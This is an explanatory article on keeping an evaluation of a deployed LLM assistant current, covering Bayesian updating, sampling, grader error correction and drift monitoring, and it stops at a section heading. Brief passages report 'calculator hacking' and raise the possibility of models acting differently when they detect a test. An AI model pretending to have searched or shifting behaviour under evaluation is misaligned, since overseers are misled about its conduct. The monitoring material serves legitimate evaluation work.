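# Updating the evaluation of a deployed AI system as new data arrives

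## What it means to keep an evaluation up to date

An evaluation measures how an AI system behaves. Someone gives the system a set of tasks, and a grader (a person or another model) decides whether each output counts as an error. The share of errors in the set is an estimate of the system's *error rate*, the share of all cases in which it fails in some defined way. Developers now commonly run evaluations before release. Keeping an evaluation up to date means measuring again after release and revising the estimate by a stated rule as evidence comes in.

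Suppose a company releases an assistant built on a large language model (LLM) and claims that at most 2% of its conversations contain a serious error. The claim rests on a launch test in which graders found 8 serious errors in 400 conversations, exactly 2%. But an assistant with a true error rate of 3% would make 8 or fewer errors in such a test about 15% of the time. So even at launch, before anything had changed, the test results were consistent with the claim but far from proving it. After release, the company grades 200 live conversations each week.

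The uncertainty in the 2% also depends on what it is meant to estimate. In a February 2026 summary of its work on statistical models for evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. NIST's *New Report* uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the fixed questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty about the wider population is larger because the test questions are only a sample from it. The company's claim is about its customers' conversations, so the larger uncertainty applies, and those conversations may also be quite unlike the test.

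### Why a launch score is a dated claim

A launch score describes one version of a system in one *context of use*, meaning its users, tasks, tools and operating conditions. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should attach a scope and an expiry date to every score. The expiry date might be perhaps weeks away for labels from crowd workers and months away for a controlled study with human raters. These periods are only illustrations, because the paper has no data on how fast scores become outdated. A fixed expiry date is also imprecise, since a system can change the day after its test or stay the same for a year.

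Changes to the system are often invisible from outside. A provider can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation), adjust a safety filter, or route requests to a different model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine give their models dated or otherwise versioned names, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the published evaluation. Outsiders include companies that build their assistants on someone else's model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service since May 2024 through several versions of the underlying model. Abraham and Bucknall could see only public material, so their study shows what outsiders can check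 but not how often undisclosed changes happen.

Even with the version fixed, test conditions differ from real ones. OpenAI has checked some of its own forecasts against live traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the replies to forecast how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. One forecast, however, was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated environment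 and the real one, and much less to changes in what users asked.

Two more of their results bear on how long a score stays valid. A detector model identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, but flagged only about 5% of live conversations. This matters if a model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it did between that model's deployment and the next one's. Updates to the system prompt complicate that comparison, but taken at face value, it means that a score can go out of date even if the model hasn't been replaced.

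Updating an evaluation does not require starting from scratch. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes a sensible distinction for people who authorise the use of a system. They need to reassess output quality after a model update, a revised prompt or a new type of request, but they can often keep the task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow.

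### What arrives after release

Later evidence varies in how useful it is for estimating a rate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts it by origin into data on the integration and use of models, data on how people use particular applications, and reports of impacts and incidents. The company with the 2% claim needs to know what total the counts from each source can be divided by.

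If graders find serious errors in 6 of 200 live conversations sampled at random this week, 3% is a direct estimate of this week's serious error rate. Not every review of live conversations gives such an estimate. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant whose team reviewed live conversations every week, after filtering them, removing duplicates and setting aside greetings and small talk. The reviewers were looking for recurring failures, such as missed emergencies. They rightly said that they were not estimating an overall safety rate, since the share of errors in the filtered conversations is not the share in ordinary use.

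Repeated tests hold the tasks constant, so a lasting change in the score is evidence of a change in the system rather than in its users. *GardenBench* (2026) is a small, cheap set of tasks meant to be run daily. During a trial in July 2026, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly between the 26th and the 27th, and on the 29th OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish one, because scores on the benchmark also fluctuate from day to day.

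Incident reports can reveal failures too rare to turn up among 200 conversations a week, but they don't give a failure rate. Ten complaints in a month could mean that the assistant got worse, that it had more customers, or that the complaints button became easier to find.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule combines what one believed before with what the new data support. Medicine uses the same terms, and *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, defines them. The *prior* is the information about the unknown quantity from before the study. The *likelihood* summarises the data from the study, and the *posterior* is the updated information after the rule has combined the two.

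Suppose the assistant's error rate can only be 2% or 5%, and the company's prior gives each rate a probability of one half. The company grades one conversation and finds a serious error. The probability of that result, called the likelihood, is 0.05 if the rate is 5% and 0.02 if it is 2%. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior probability gives 0.025 and 0.010. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the posterior, which is 71% for the higher rate and 29% for the lower. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next conversation.

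A clean conversation shifts the odds far less than an error does, because its probability is nearly the same under both rates (0.95 and 0.98). After that single error, it takes about 30 clean conversations to bring the two rates back to even odds. When errors are rare, graders spend most of their effort on cases that each provide very little information.

A real analysis covers every possible rate, not just two, and a family of curves called Beta distributions makes the calculation easy. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) sets up LLM evaluation this way. A judge gives each output a yes-or-no label, and the counts update a prior on how often the behaviour occurs, separately for each prompt.

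### False alarms and missed problems

After computing a posterior, the company still has to decide whether to act. Suppose it investigates whenever a week's 200 conversations contain 8 or more serious errors. If the true rate is 2%, the average week has 4 errors, but about one week in twenty will reach 8 by chance. The resulting investigation is a *false alarm*: the company has concluded that the system breaches its limit, or has changed, when it hasn't. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the count will still stay below 8 in about 45% of weeks, and each of those weeks is a *missed problem*. Lowering the threshold to 6 would catch the problem in more weeks but also set off more false alarms. Grading more conversations can reduce both false alarms and missed problems, but it takes more work.

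In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) treats monitoring a deployed system as this kind of trade-off over time, between limiting false alarms while the system is stable and detecting a change quickly once it occurs. The chance of at least one false alarm grows as checks are repeated. A rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm each week has roughly a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year, even if the error rate never changes.

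Checking results repeatedly also tempts people to use them to decide when to stop collecting data, a practice statisticians call *optional stopping*. For example, the company might grade another batch only if the first one looks bad. Statisticians disagree about how much this harms a Bayesian conclusion. Some hold that the posterior means the same thing however data collection ended. Others answer that a procedure is bad if it misleads its users too often, whatever its posterior means.

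### What simple updating takes for granted

The arithmetic gives a trustworthy answer only if the graded conversations are representative of the conversations people have with the system. If the company grades only English conversations, its posterior describes only English conversations. Grading ten times as many makes the posterior narrower but no more relevant to people who use the system in other languages.

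The model of the data also has to be right. In the two-rate example, every conversation was an independent draw with the same chance of error, and the grader was infallible. Neither assumption is safe in live use. Xie points out that interactions depend on one another because users adapt to earlier answers, the sources a system consults change, and tools create feedback loops. If one broken tool caused six serious errors in an afternoon, simple updating would count them as six separate pieces of evidence about the assistant in general, when they are closer to one. Graders can also miss errors. If they catch only half of the serious ones, a true rate of 4% will be measured as 2%.

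Simple updating also assumes that the error rate stays constant. Suppose the company pools all its results. After the launch test and ten ordinary weeks, it has 48 errors in 2,400 conversations, still 2%. Then the true rate jumps to 4%. Five weeks later, the pooled rate is only about 2.6%, because most of the pooled conversations came before the change. Developers do miss losses of quality, and Anthropic has published reports of some in its Claude models that its own evaluations failed to catch.

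### NIST's survey of monitoring practice

NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), examines how well practitioners cope with all this. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. One workshop brought together 33 experts from federal agencies, another 26 from academia, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 attendees from across the AI supply chain. Reviewers sorted the workshop notes and excerpts from the papers by theme and arrived at six categories of monitoring.

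| Category | What it asks | Some of the gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Setting baselines and thresholds; detecting drift; scarce reliable labels |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines; indirect costs |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little research on feedback between people and AI; burden of collecting user feedback |
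| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations; complicated policy landscape |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit; harms that incident logs do not capture |

*Drift*, in the first row, means change over time in the system, its inputs, or the relation between inputs and errors. The 2% claim falls under functionality, where the gaps are basic. Attendees asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline and how large a deviation from it should trigger a review. They also lacked reliable labels to check outputs against. In live use, such labels are often late, expensive or nonexistent.

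Other complaints applied to all six categories: a lack of trusted guidelines for methods and tools, little sharing of information about incidents, vendors releasing new features faster than anyone can work out how to monitor them, and high costs. This evidence is limited because the workshops produced notes, not recordings, and the organisers chose whom to invite to the two smaller ones. Rao and colleagues can therefore show what informed people find difficult, but not how common each difficulty is.

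Several of the remarks concern statistics. One attendee called the measurement of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored." Another asked how statistical methods need to change between development and continuous use in production. The document lists that question as open, along with how often to monitor ("Does continuous really mean continuous?"). One attendee warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, unless they are unhappy, which makes the replies a poor basis for estimating how often the system fails.

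## Choosing what to measure and sampling live use

Nobody can check the 2% claim until the company says what counts as a serious error, what unit it is counting, and whose conversations the claim covers. It should write these answers down before new data arrive, because graders who settle two of a week's borderline cases after seeing the total can move the weekly rate by a percentage point.

### The error, the unit and the population

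A usable definition is specific enough that two graders working independently would usually agree. "A false statement or wrong action that could cost the customer money or harm their health" is easier to apply than "a bad answer". The definition also has to cover the ways the system actually fails. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automatic checks with human review for an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, using generated conversations of five to nine customer turns. In one batch, reviewers found 9 recurring faults, of which the automatic pass-or-fail check had caught 2. In a larger batch, the check passed all 100 conversations, but reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

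The low catch rate was mostly due to how the checks were set up. An LLM grader scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, with no category for losing track of the cart or mishandling the customer's confirmation. The grader often described such faults in its notes, but it filed 113 of 114 under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check did not use those scores and was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed rules. The low catch rate is therefore poor evidence about what LLM graders can detect.

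Many of the missed faults also spanned several turns. One test customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A grader who reads only the last reply sees a polite confirmation, so the unit being graded has to include enough of the conversation to contain the error.

The same system's error rate also depends on whether it is measured per answer, per conversation or per task. Suppose each answer or agent step has a 0.4% chance of containing a serious error, independently of the others. A conversation of five answers then contains at least one error about 2% of the time, and an agent task of twenty steps nearly 8% of the time.

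The population is the full set of cases that the claim is about. The company must decide whether to include abandoned conversations, staff accounts and customers whose privacy settings stop graders from reading what they wrote. It must also decide whether to give equal weight to each conversation or to each customer, since a few heavy users can dominate a count of conversations. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted to know who was using a system, such as children or doctors, because that changes how much an error matters. Rao and colleagues list the lack of such information as a gap in current monitoring.

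### Why complaints cannot replace a random sample

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, however well or badly it went. Complaints come from conversations that went badly, and only some kinds of error produce them. Customers notice when an order fails to arrive, but a customer who believes a wrong explanation of the refund policy has no reason to complain until they learn it was wrong. Multiplying the number of complaints by some factor can't correct for this, because the right factor is unknown and differs for each kind of error.

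Incident reports pass through even more filters. Rao and colleagues note that people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or they don't know they can, that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents, and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Each public incident database also uses its own criteria. Incident reports can still alert the company to a kind of error that its definition left out.

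A company can create the same bias by sending human reviewers only the conversations that an LLM grader marks as doubtful. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average taken over cases selected this way can converge to the wrong value, even as the number of reviews grows without limit.

### Weighting an unequal sample

Grading a larger share of risky conversations is sensible as long as the company corrects for it when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose a filter flags 10% of the assistant's traffic as risky, perhaps because those conversations mention medicines or money. The company grades 100 flagged conversations and finds 10 serious errors, then grades 100 unflagged ones and finds 1. Pooling them gives 11 errors in 200, or 5.5%, which makes the assistant seem far over its limit. But flagged conversations make up half of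 the sample and only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of traffic gives 0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.9%.

The same estimate can be calculated by weighting each graded conversation. If the week had 10,000 conversations, 1,000 were flagged, so each of the 100 graded ones represents 10. Each graded conversation from the rest represents 90. With 10 errors in the flagged sample and 1 in the other, the estimated total is 10 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 190 errors in 10,000 conversations, which is again 1.9%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each case is weighted in proportion to one divided by its chance of selection. Ao and colleagues use it to correct reviews whose selection depends on the machine's score, and they give every case some chance of review. This is essential because weighting can't account for errors in unflagged conversations if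 graders never open any of them.

The 1.9% estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on the single error found among the unflagged conversations. Two errors there would have made it 2.8%, and none would have made it 1.0%. Its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.94 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.97 from a simple random sample of 200. Grading equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations is a good way to learn what goes wrong in risky ones, but grading about 50 flagged and 150 unflagged would estimate the overall rate more precisely, with a standard error of about 0.85 points. The weights must also be current, since the overall rate rises if risky traffic becomes more common.

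### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

All of this assumes that graders are always right. Suppose an LLM grader catches 90% of serious errors and wrongly flags 2% of clean conversations. If 200 of 10,000 conversations contain serious errors, a true rate of 2%, the grader flags 180 of them, along with 196 of the 9,800 clean conversations. It therefore flags 376 conversations, or about 3.8%, which is nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of its flags are false.

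Misses lower the reported failure rate and false flags raise it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the true rate determines which effect is larger. This grader overstates the rate when the true rate is below about 17% and understates it above that, so for a system that rarely fails, false flags cause most of the error.

If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can undo their effect. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in terms of failure rates:

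true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (3.76% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 2%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The company has to estimate the two error rates by having people grade some of the same cases, and the method often fails at this step. Suppose people check 200 clean conversations and find that the grader wrongly flagged 4. The measured false-flag rate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%. The corrected error rate would be 3.1% using the first figure and below zero using the second. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a grader that checked whether recommended items were really in a catalogue. On the MovieLens film data, one of the grader's error rates was estimated from only 3 human labels,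 and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

Even if every other quantity were known exactly, estimating the corrected rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,700 human-checked clean conversations, according to the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use. They recommend a small pilot to decide which kind of case needs more human labels. In this example, the best mix is about 23 clean conversations for every error, because there are few errors to miss.

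A weak grader makes the estimate less accurate, because the formula divides by the gap between the catch rate and the false-flag rate. If a grader catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of clean cases, the gap is 0.3, so dividing by it more than triples any mistake in the numerator.

The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in live use as they were on the human-checked cases. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these results to correct its judgments on 65,704 pairs. The human-checked set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same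 for those pairs. Such assumptions can fail badly, as with the catalogue grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which was wrong on 2.3% of items from MovieLens and 21.8% of items from Amazon.

Human graders make mistakes as well. If people miss 10% of serious errors and wrongly flag 1% of clean conversations, they will report a true serious-error rate of 2% as 2.8%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that comparing a machine grader with such labels measures its agreement with people rather than its accuracy. The company can make a further correction if it knows the human error rates and if people and the machine don't tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The second condition is doubtful when a case is hard for everyone.

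### Using a few human grades to correct many machine grades

A company that already grades a random sample by hand can use it to correct the machine grader's error rate more directly. Suppose that over five weeks people grade their usual 200 live conversations a week, 1,000 in all, and find serious errors in 20, or 2%. The machine grader scores 20,000 conversations from the same weeks, including those 1,000. It flags 3.76% of the full set and 3.8% of the human-graded part, where its rate is 1.8 percentage points too high. Subtracting that gap from 3.76% gives an estimated serious-error rate of 1.96%.

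This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that use a small set of trusted labels to correct a large set of machine-generated ones. The human-graded cases must be a random sample of the traffic that the machine is grading, but the grader's error rates can vary from one kind of conversation to another. Lee and colleagues show that when the human-graded cases come from a different mix of conversations but the grader's error rates hold steady, the Rogan–Gladen formula still works, while the subtraction method can be biased.

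The effective sample size measures how much the 20,000 machine grades help. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines it as the number of fully human-labelled cases that would give an equally narrow interval. In this example, subtracting the whole gap gives an effective sample size of about 900, which is less than the 1,000 human grades the company already has. The machine grades add more noise than they remove because the grader disagrees with people slightly more often than the assistant makes errors.

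A refined version of the estimate avoids this loss. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as the human-graded rate plus a fraction of the difference between the machine's rate on the full set and its rate on the human-graded part. The analyst picks the fraction that makes the result most precise. Here that fraction is a little under a half, and the estimate is then about as precise as one from 1,650 human grades. This reduces the human grading needed but doesn't replace it.

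Human graders should not see the machine's verdict before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labelling form and lists as a limitation that this biases the human labels towards the machine's.

### When the grader changes

An LLM grader can change when its provider updates it, even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose a new version still catches 90% of serious errors but wrongly flags 3% of clean conversations instead of 2%. If 2% of conversations still contain serious errors, the reported rate rises from about 3.8% to about 4.7%. Correcting the new rate with the old version's error rates gives 3.1%, so the assistant now appears to break its limit.

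Upgrading a grader can change its scores in several ways, though people often expect newer graders to be stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Gemma was stricter on a specially built test set, but the difference on the wider pool was too small to be sure of. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although it still wrote a tailored justification for each one. A company could adjust for a grader that has become uniformly stricter, but no adjustment can recover differences between proposals when the grader scores nearly all of them alike.

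Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 calls before switching. That would expose a collapse like Mistral's but would probably miss the change in the example above, since the old grader would falsely flag about 4 of 200 clean conversations and the new one about 6.

A grader can also change without notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items and having the current grader rescore one at regular intervals. The items and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader. If an alarm on the fixed items comes before the alarm on live output, or soon enough after it, the method attributes the shift to the grader. Li tested this with two real changes. When a different model version took over the grading, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. When the grader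 received a stricter prompt, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs on one data set and in all 240 on another.

The fixed items need to be re-scored often. Otherwise, when the grader changes, the alarm on live scores can go off long before the alarm on the fixed items, and the company will wrongly blame the assistant. If the assistant and the grader change together, the method reports only the grader's change. Fixed items also can't show how the grader handles new kinds of conversation, which is a reason to keep grading new conversations by hand.

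Changing the assistant while keeping the same grader also needs care. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and found that the graders were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. Using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

### When conversations are not independent

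Conversations from the same customer tend to resemble each other. For example, someone who keeps asking about an unusual product will keep running into the same gap in the assistant's knowledge. Suppose the company grades 600 conversations, ten from each of 60 customers. If 2% of conversations contain a serious error and the correlation between errors in the same customer's conversations is 0.2, then a conversation has about a 22% chance of containing a serious error when another from the same customer does.

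The standard adjustment from survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per group and r is the correlation within a group. Here the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 600 conversations carry about as much information as 214 independent ones. The margin of error grows from about 1.1 percentage points either way to about 1.9. A company that ignores the correlation will be too sure of its estimate and raise more false alarms.

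Errors with a shared cause, such as a broken tool, are dependent in the same way. When the groups are known, a simple remedy is to average the results within each group and treat the groups as the independent observations, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* does. The company could also spread its grading over more customers. If it grades one conversation from each, it must give heavy users more weight, or its estimate will describe the average customer instead of the average conversation.

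### Late outcomes, and outcomes that the system changes

Sometimes a grader can't tell from the transcript whether an answer was wrong. A user may learn that tax advice was bad only when the tax office writes back. If half of these errors surface within a week and the rest take months, the latest week will always look about twice as good as the older ones. The company can avoid this by comparing weeks at the same age, for example by counting only the errors that surfaced within seven days of the answer.

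Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, discuss a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days. They suggest also tracking how well it predicts survival to 5 days, as an early warning. The early measure doesn't have to be a perfect stand-in for 30-day performance, because it only prompts an investigation.

They also describe a harder problem. Suppose a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall, staff give treatment, and the pressure stays up. You can't tell from the record whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked. As a result, the model's predictions will look less accurate the better it is at prompting useful treatment. The cleanest solution is to withhold the predictions for a random group of patients and track their outcomes, but that may be unethical. Statistical adjustment avoids the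 ethical problem but requires strong assumptions that must hold for as long as monitoring continues.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, worked out when a hospital can learn enough about a model's accuracy from the patients who received only standard care. ("Performativity" means that predictions alter what they predict.) Those patients are not typical. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of some complication and another 900 a 5% risk. Count it as wrong when a high-risk patient stays well or a low-risk patient falls ill. If doctors give extra treatment to 20 of the high-risk patients, the model is wrong for 93 of the other 980, or 9.5%. If doctors come to trust the model and treat 80, it is wrong for 57 of the other 920, or 6.2%, so it appears to have improved when only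 the doctors' behaviour has changed.

The proposed solution is to compare patients who have the same predicted risk. In this example, 40% of untreated high-risk patients fall ill whether doctors treat 20 patients or 80. The comparison works if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how those patients would have fared without extra treatment. The second is that any difference between untreated patients and the rest stays constant over time. The monitor then keeps a running total of departures from the earlier relation between predicted risk and outcome, and raises an alarm when the total gets too large.

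In a simulation where doctors suddenly began to rely much more on the predictions, a monitor of the overall misclassification rate produced far too many false alarms, while the new method kept false alarms to the intended rate. In other simulations, where the model had deteriorated most for the patients it rated as highest-risk, greater trust delayed detection because doctors were treating the patients who would have revealed the problem. A rival method, which used inverse-probability weights, detected nothing when trust was high, because hardly any high-risk patients went untreated and so there was almost nobody to weight up.

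Feng and colleagues then replayed hospital records from 2,434 surgical patients through a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. They trained it on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm came in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and their health, so a real decline is plausible. However, Feng and colleagues couldn't confirm from the records when it began, and they had to assume that treatment decisions met their first condition. A version that they kept retraining raised no alarm when they monitored it from October 2020. Its score for ranking patients by risk rose from 0.54 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, so it was still a weak predictor.

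## Updating the error rate with Bayes' rule

Once the company has a random sample and graders it trusts, revising the 2% claim takes only a few additions. It is harder to decide how much weight to give the launch test and whether evidence about one group of customers should count for another.

### The Beta-binomial calculation

Let θ stand for the unknown error rate. If every conversation has the same chance θ of containing a serious error, independently of the others, then the likelihood of finding x errors in n conversations is proportional to

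θˣ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ

with one factor of θ for each error and one factor of 1 − θ for each clean conversation. Statisticians call this the binomial model.

The prior has to give some weight to every possible rate between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), does this with a curve proportional to θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, whose mean is a/(a + b). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the exponents add up:

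θᵃ⁺ˣ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˣ⁻¹

If the prior is Beta(a, b) and x of n new conversations contain errors, the posterior is another Beta curve, Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The company adds the number of new conversations with errors to the first parameter and the number of new clean conversations to the second. The prior therefore has the same effect as a record of a conversations with errors and b clean ones, whether or not anyone observed them.

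Because the update is only addition, the posterior doesn't depend on how the company divides up the data. Updating after each of three weeks gives the same result as updating once on all three. For the same reason, the posterior ignores trends. Weeks with 1, 5 and 15 errors lead to the same posterior as weeks with 15, 5 and 1, although the first series suggests that the assistant is getting worse.

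### Three weeks of data

The launch test found 8 serious errors in 400 conversations. The company thinks test conversations are only a rough guide to live ones, so it counts each test conversation as a quarter of a live one. That leaves 2 errors and 98 clean conversations, so the prior is Beta(2, 98). In the first three weeks after release, graders check 200 conversations each week and find 7, 5 and 9 serious errors.

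| | New errors | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval | Probability that the rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | – | Beta(2, 98) | 2.0% | 0.2% to 5.5% | 41% |
| Week 1 | 7 | Beta(9, 291) | 3.0% | 1.4% to 5.2% | 85% |
| Week 2 | 5 | Beta(14, 486) | 2.8% | 1.5% to 4.4% | 87% |
| Week 3 | 9 | Beta(23, 677) | 3.3% | 2.1% to 4.7% | 98% |

In week 2 the estimated error rate fell, but the probability of a breach rose slightly. That week's rate of 2.5% was below the running estimate but still above the limit, and the 200 additional conversations narrowed the distribution.

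The 98% is the probability that the error rate is over the limit by any amount, so a rate of 2.1% would count. The same posterior gives a probability of only about 15% that the rate is above 4%. The company has now looked at its results three times, and it is disputed whether that weakens the 98%.

### How much the prior matters

The prior counts as much as 100 conversations, while 600 have been graded since release. If the company had counted the launch test in full, the final probability would have been 97% instead of 98%, so the discount makes little difference here. Other priors can make more difference. The next table gives the probability that the error rate exceeds 2% under four priors.

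| Prior | Before release | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch test at quarter weight, Beta(2, 98) | 41% | 85% | 87% | 98% |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 98% | 95% | 94% | >99% |
| Sceptical of the claim, Beta(4, 96) | 86% | 96% | 95% | >99% |
| Confident in the assistant, Beta(5, 495) | 3% | 26% | 38% | 78% |

The flat prior treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. It makes a breach 98% probable before anyone has graded a conversation, so it isn't neutral for rare errors, although people often choose it because it seems to be. It distorts the result only slightly in this case because it carries only as much weight as two conversations.

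The sceptical prior might belong to an outside reviewer who expects an error rate of about 4%. The confident one might belong to an engineer who expects 1%, as firmly as if 500 conversations supported it. After three weeks only the engineer still seriously doubts that there is a breach, giving it a probability of 78%, and two more weeks with 7 errors each would raise that above 95% too. The 78% is reasonable if the company has evidence worth 500 representative live conversations, but otherwise it mostly reflects optimism. The company should choose its prior before the data arrive and publish the result under a few others as well.

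A good prior helps most when data are scarce. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) estimated an image classifier's accuracy on each of 100 classes. The prior for each class came from the classifier's own average confidence and had the same weight as two labelled images. With an average of two labels per class, the typical error of the estimates was 15.0 percentage points, compared with 30.7 with a flat prior. With ten labels per class, the errors were closer, at 10.9 and 13.3 points.

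Priors can also come from tests of other systems. For *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Xiao, Su and colleagues ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions, then used the success rates to calculate where a new model probably ranks among the six. With 20 questions, the most likely position generally still had a probability of at least 65%, but with 10 or fewer the ranking became ambiguous. The method treats the questions as independent, and the researchers judged it mainly by whether its answers stayed stable as they removed questions, which doesn't establish that the answers were correct.

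### Credible intervals and predictions

The intervals in the first table are *credible intervals*. A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the prior, the data and the model. For the more familiar confidence interval, 95% means that if people repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. With plenty of data and a weak prior, the two intervals are usually almost the same.

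Bayesian credible intervals and confidence intervals can differ a lot in small samples. Suppose graders find no errors in 20 conversations. The textbook confidence interval, which relies on a normal approximation, runs from 0% to 0%, as if the assistant could not fail. Starting from a flat prior, the posterior puts 95% of its probability between 0% and about 13%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a statistics package that mostly uses non-Bayesian methods, but it acknowledges that one of its own interval recommendations is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

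A credible interval covers only the uncertainty that the model includes, and the binomial model leaves out grading mistakes.

The company can test the model by predicting next week's count. After week 3, the expected number of errors in 200 conversations is 6.6. Averaging over the posterior uncertainty in the true rate and the chance variation in the count gives a 95% probability of between 2 and 12 errors. The chance of 16 or more is about 0.4%, so a count that high would be a reason to doubt the model rather than just raise the estimate. The rate might have changed, or a single fault might have caused many of the errors. Week 1 was unremarkable by the same test, because the prior gave a probability of about 20% to 7 or more errors.

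When errors cluster, counts vary more than the binomial model allows. A common remedy is to let the error rate vary between clusters according to a Beta distribution, which gives a *beta-binomial* model of the counts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studied LLM graders that rated the same answers repeatedly and tended to repeat their mistakes. In all 42 settings, the binomial model's interval for how often the graders accepted wrong answers missed the value computed from human labels. The beta-binomial interval contained that value in 31 of the 42 settings, still well short of the nominal 95%.

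Mild clustering is harder to spot. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) tests several predictive checks on simulated counts that vary more than a binomial model allows. As the extra variation shrinks, a model that allows for it becomes the same as the binomial model. The company therefore could not determine which model it needs from three weekly counts of 7, 5 and 9, which are consistent with either.

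### Ranking models from repeated runs

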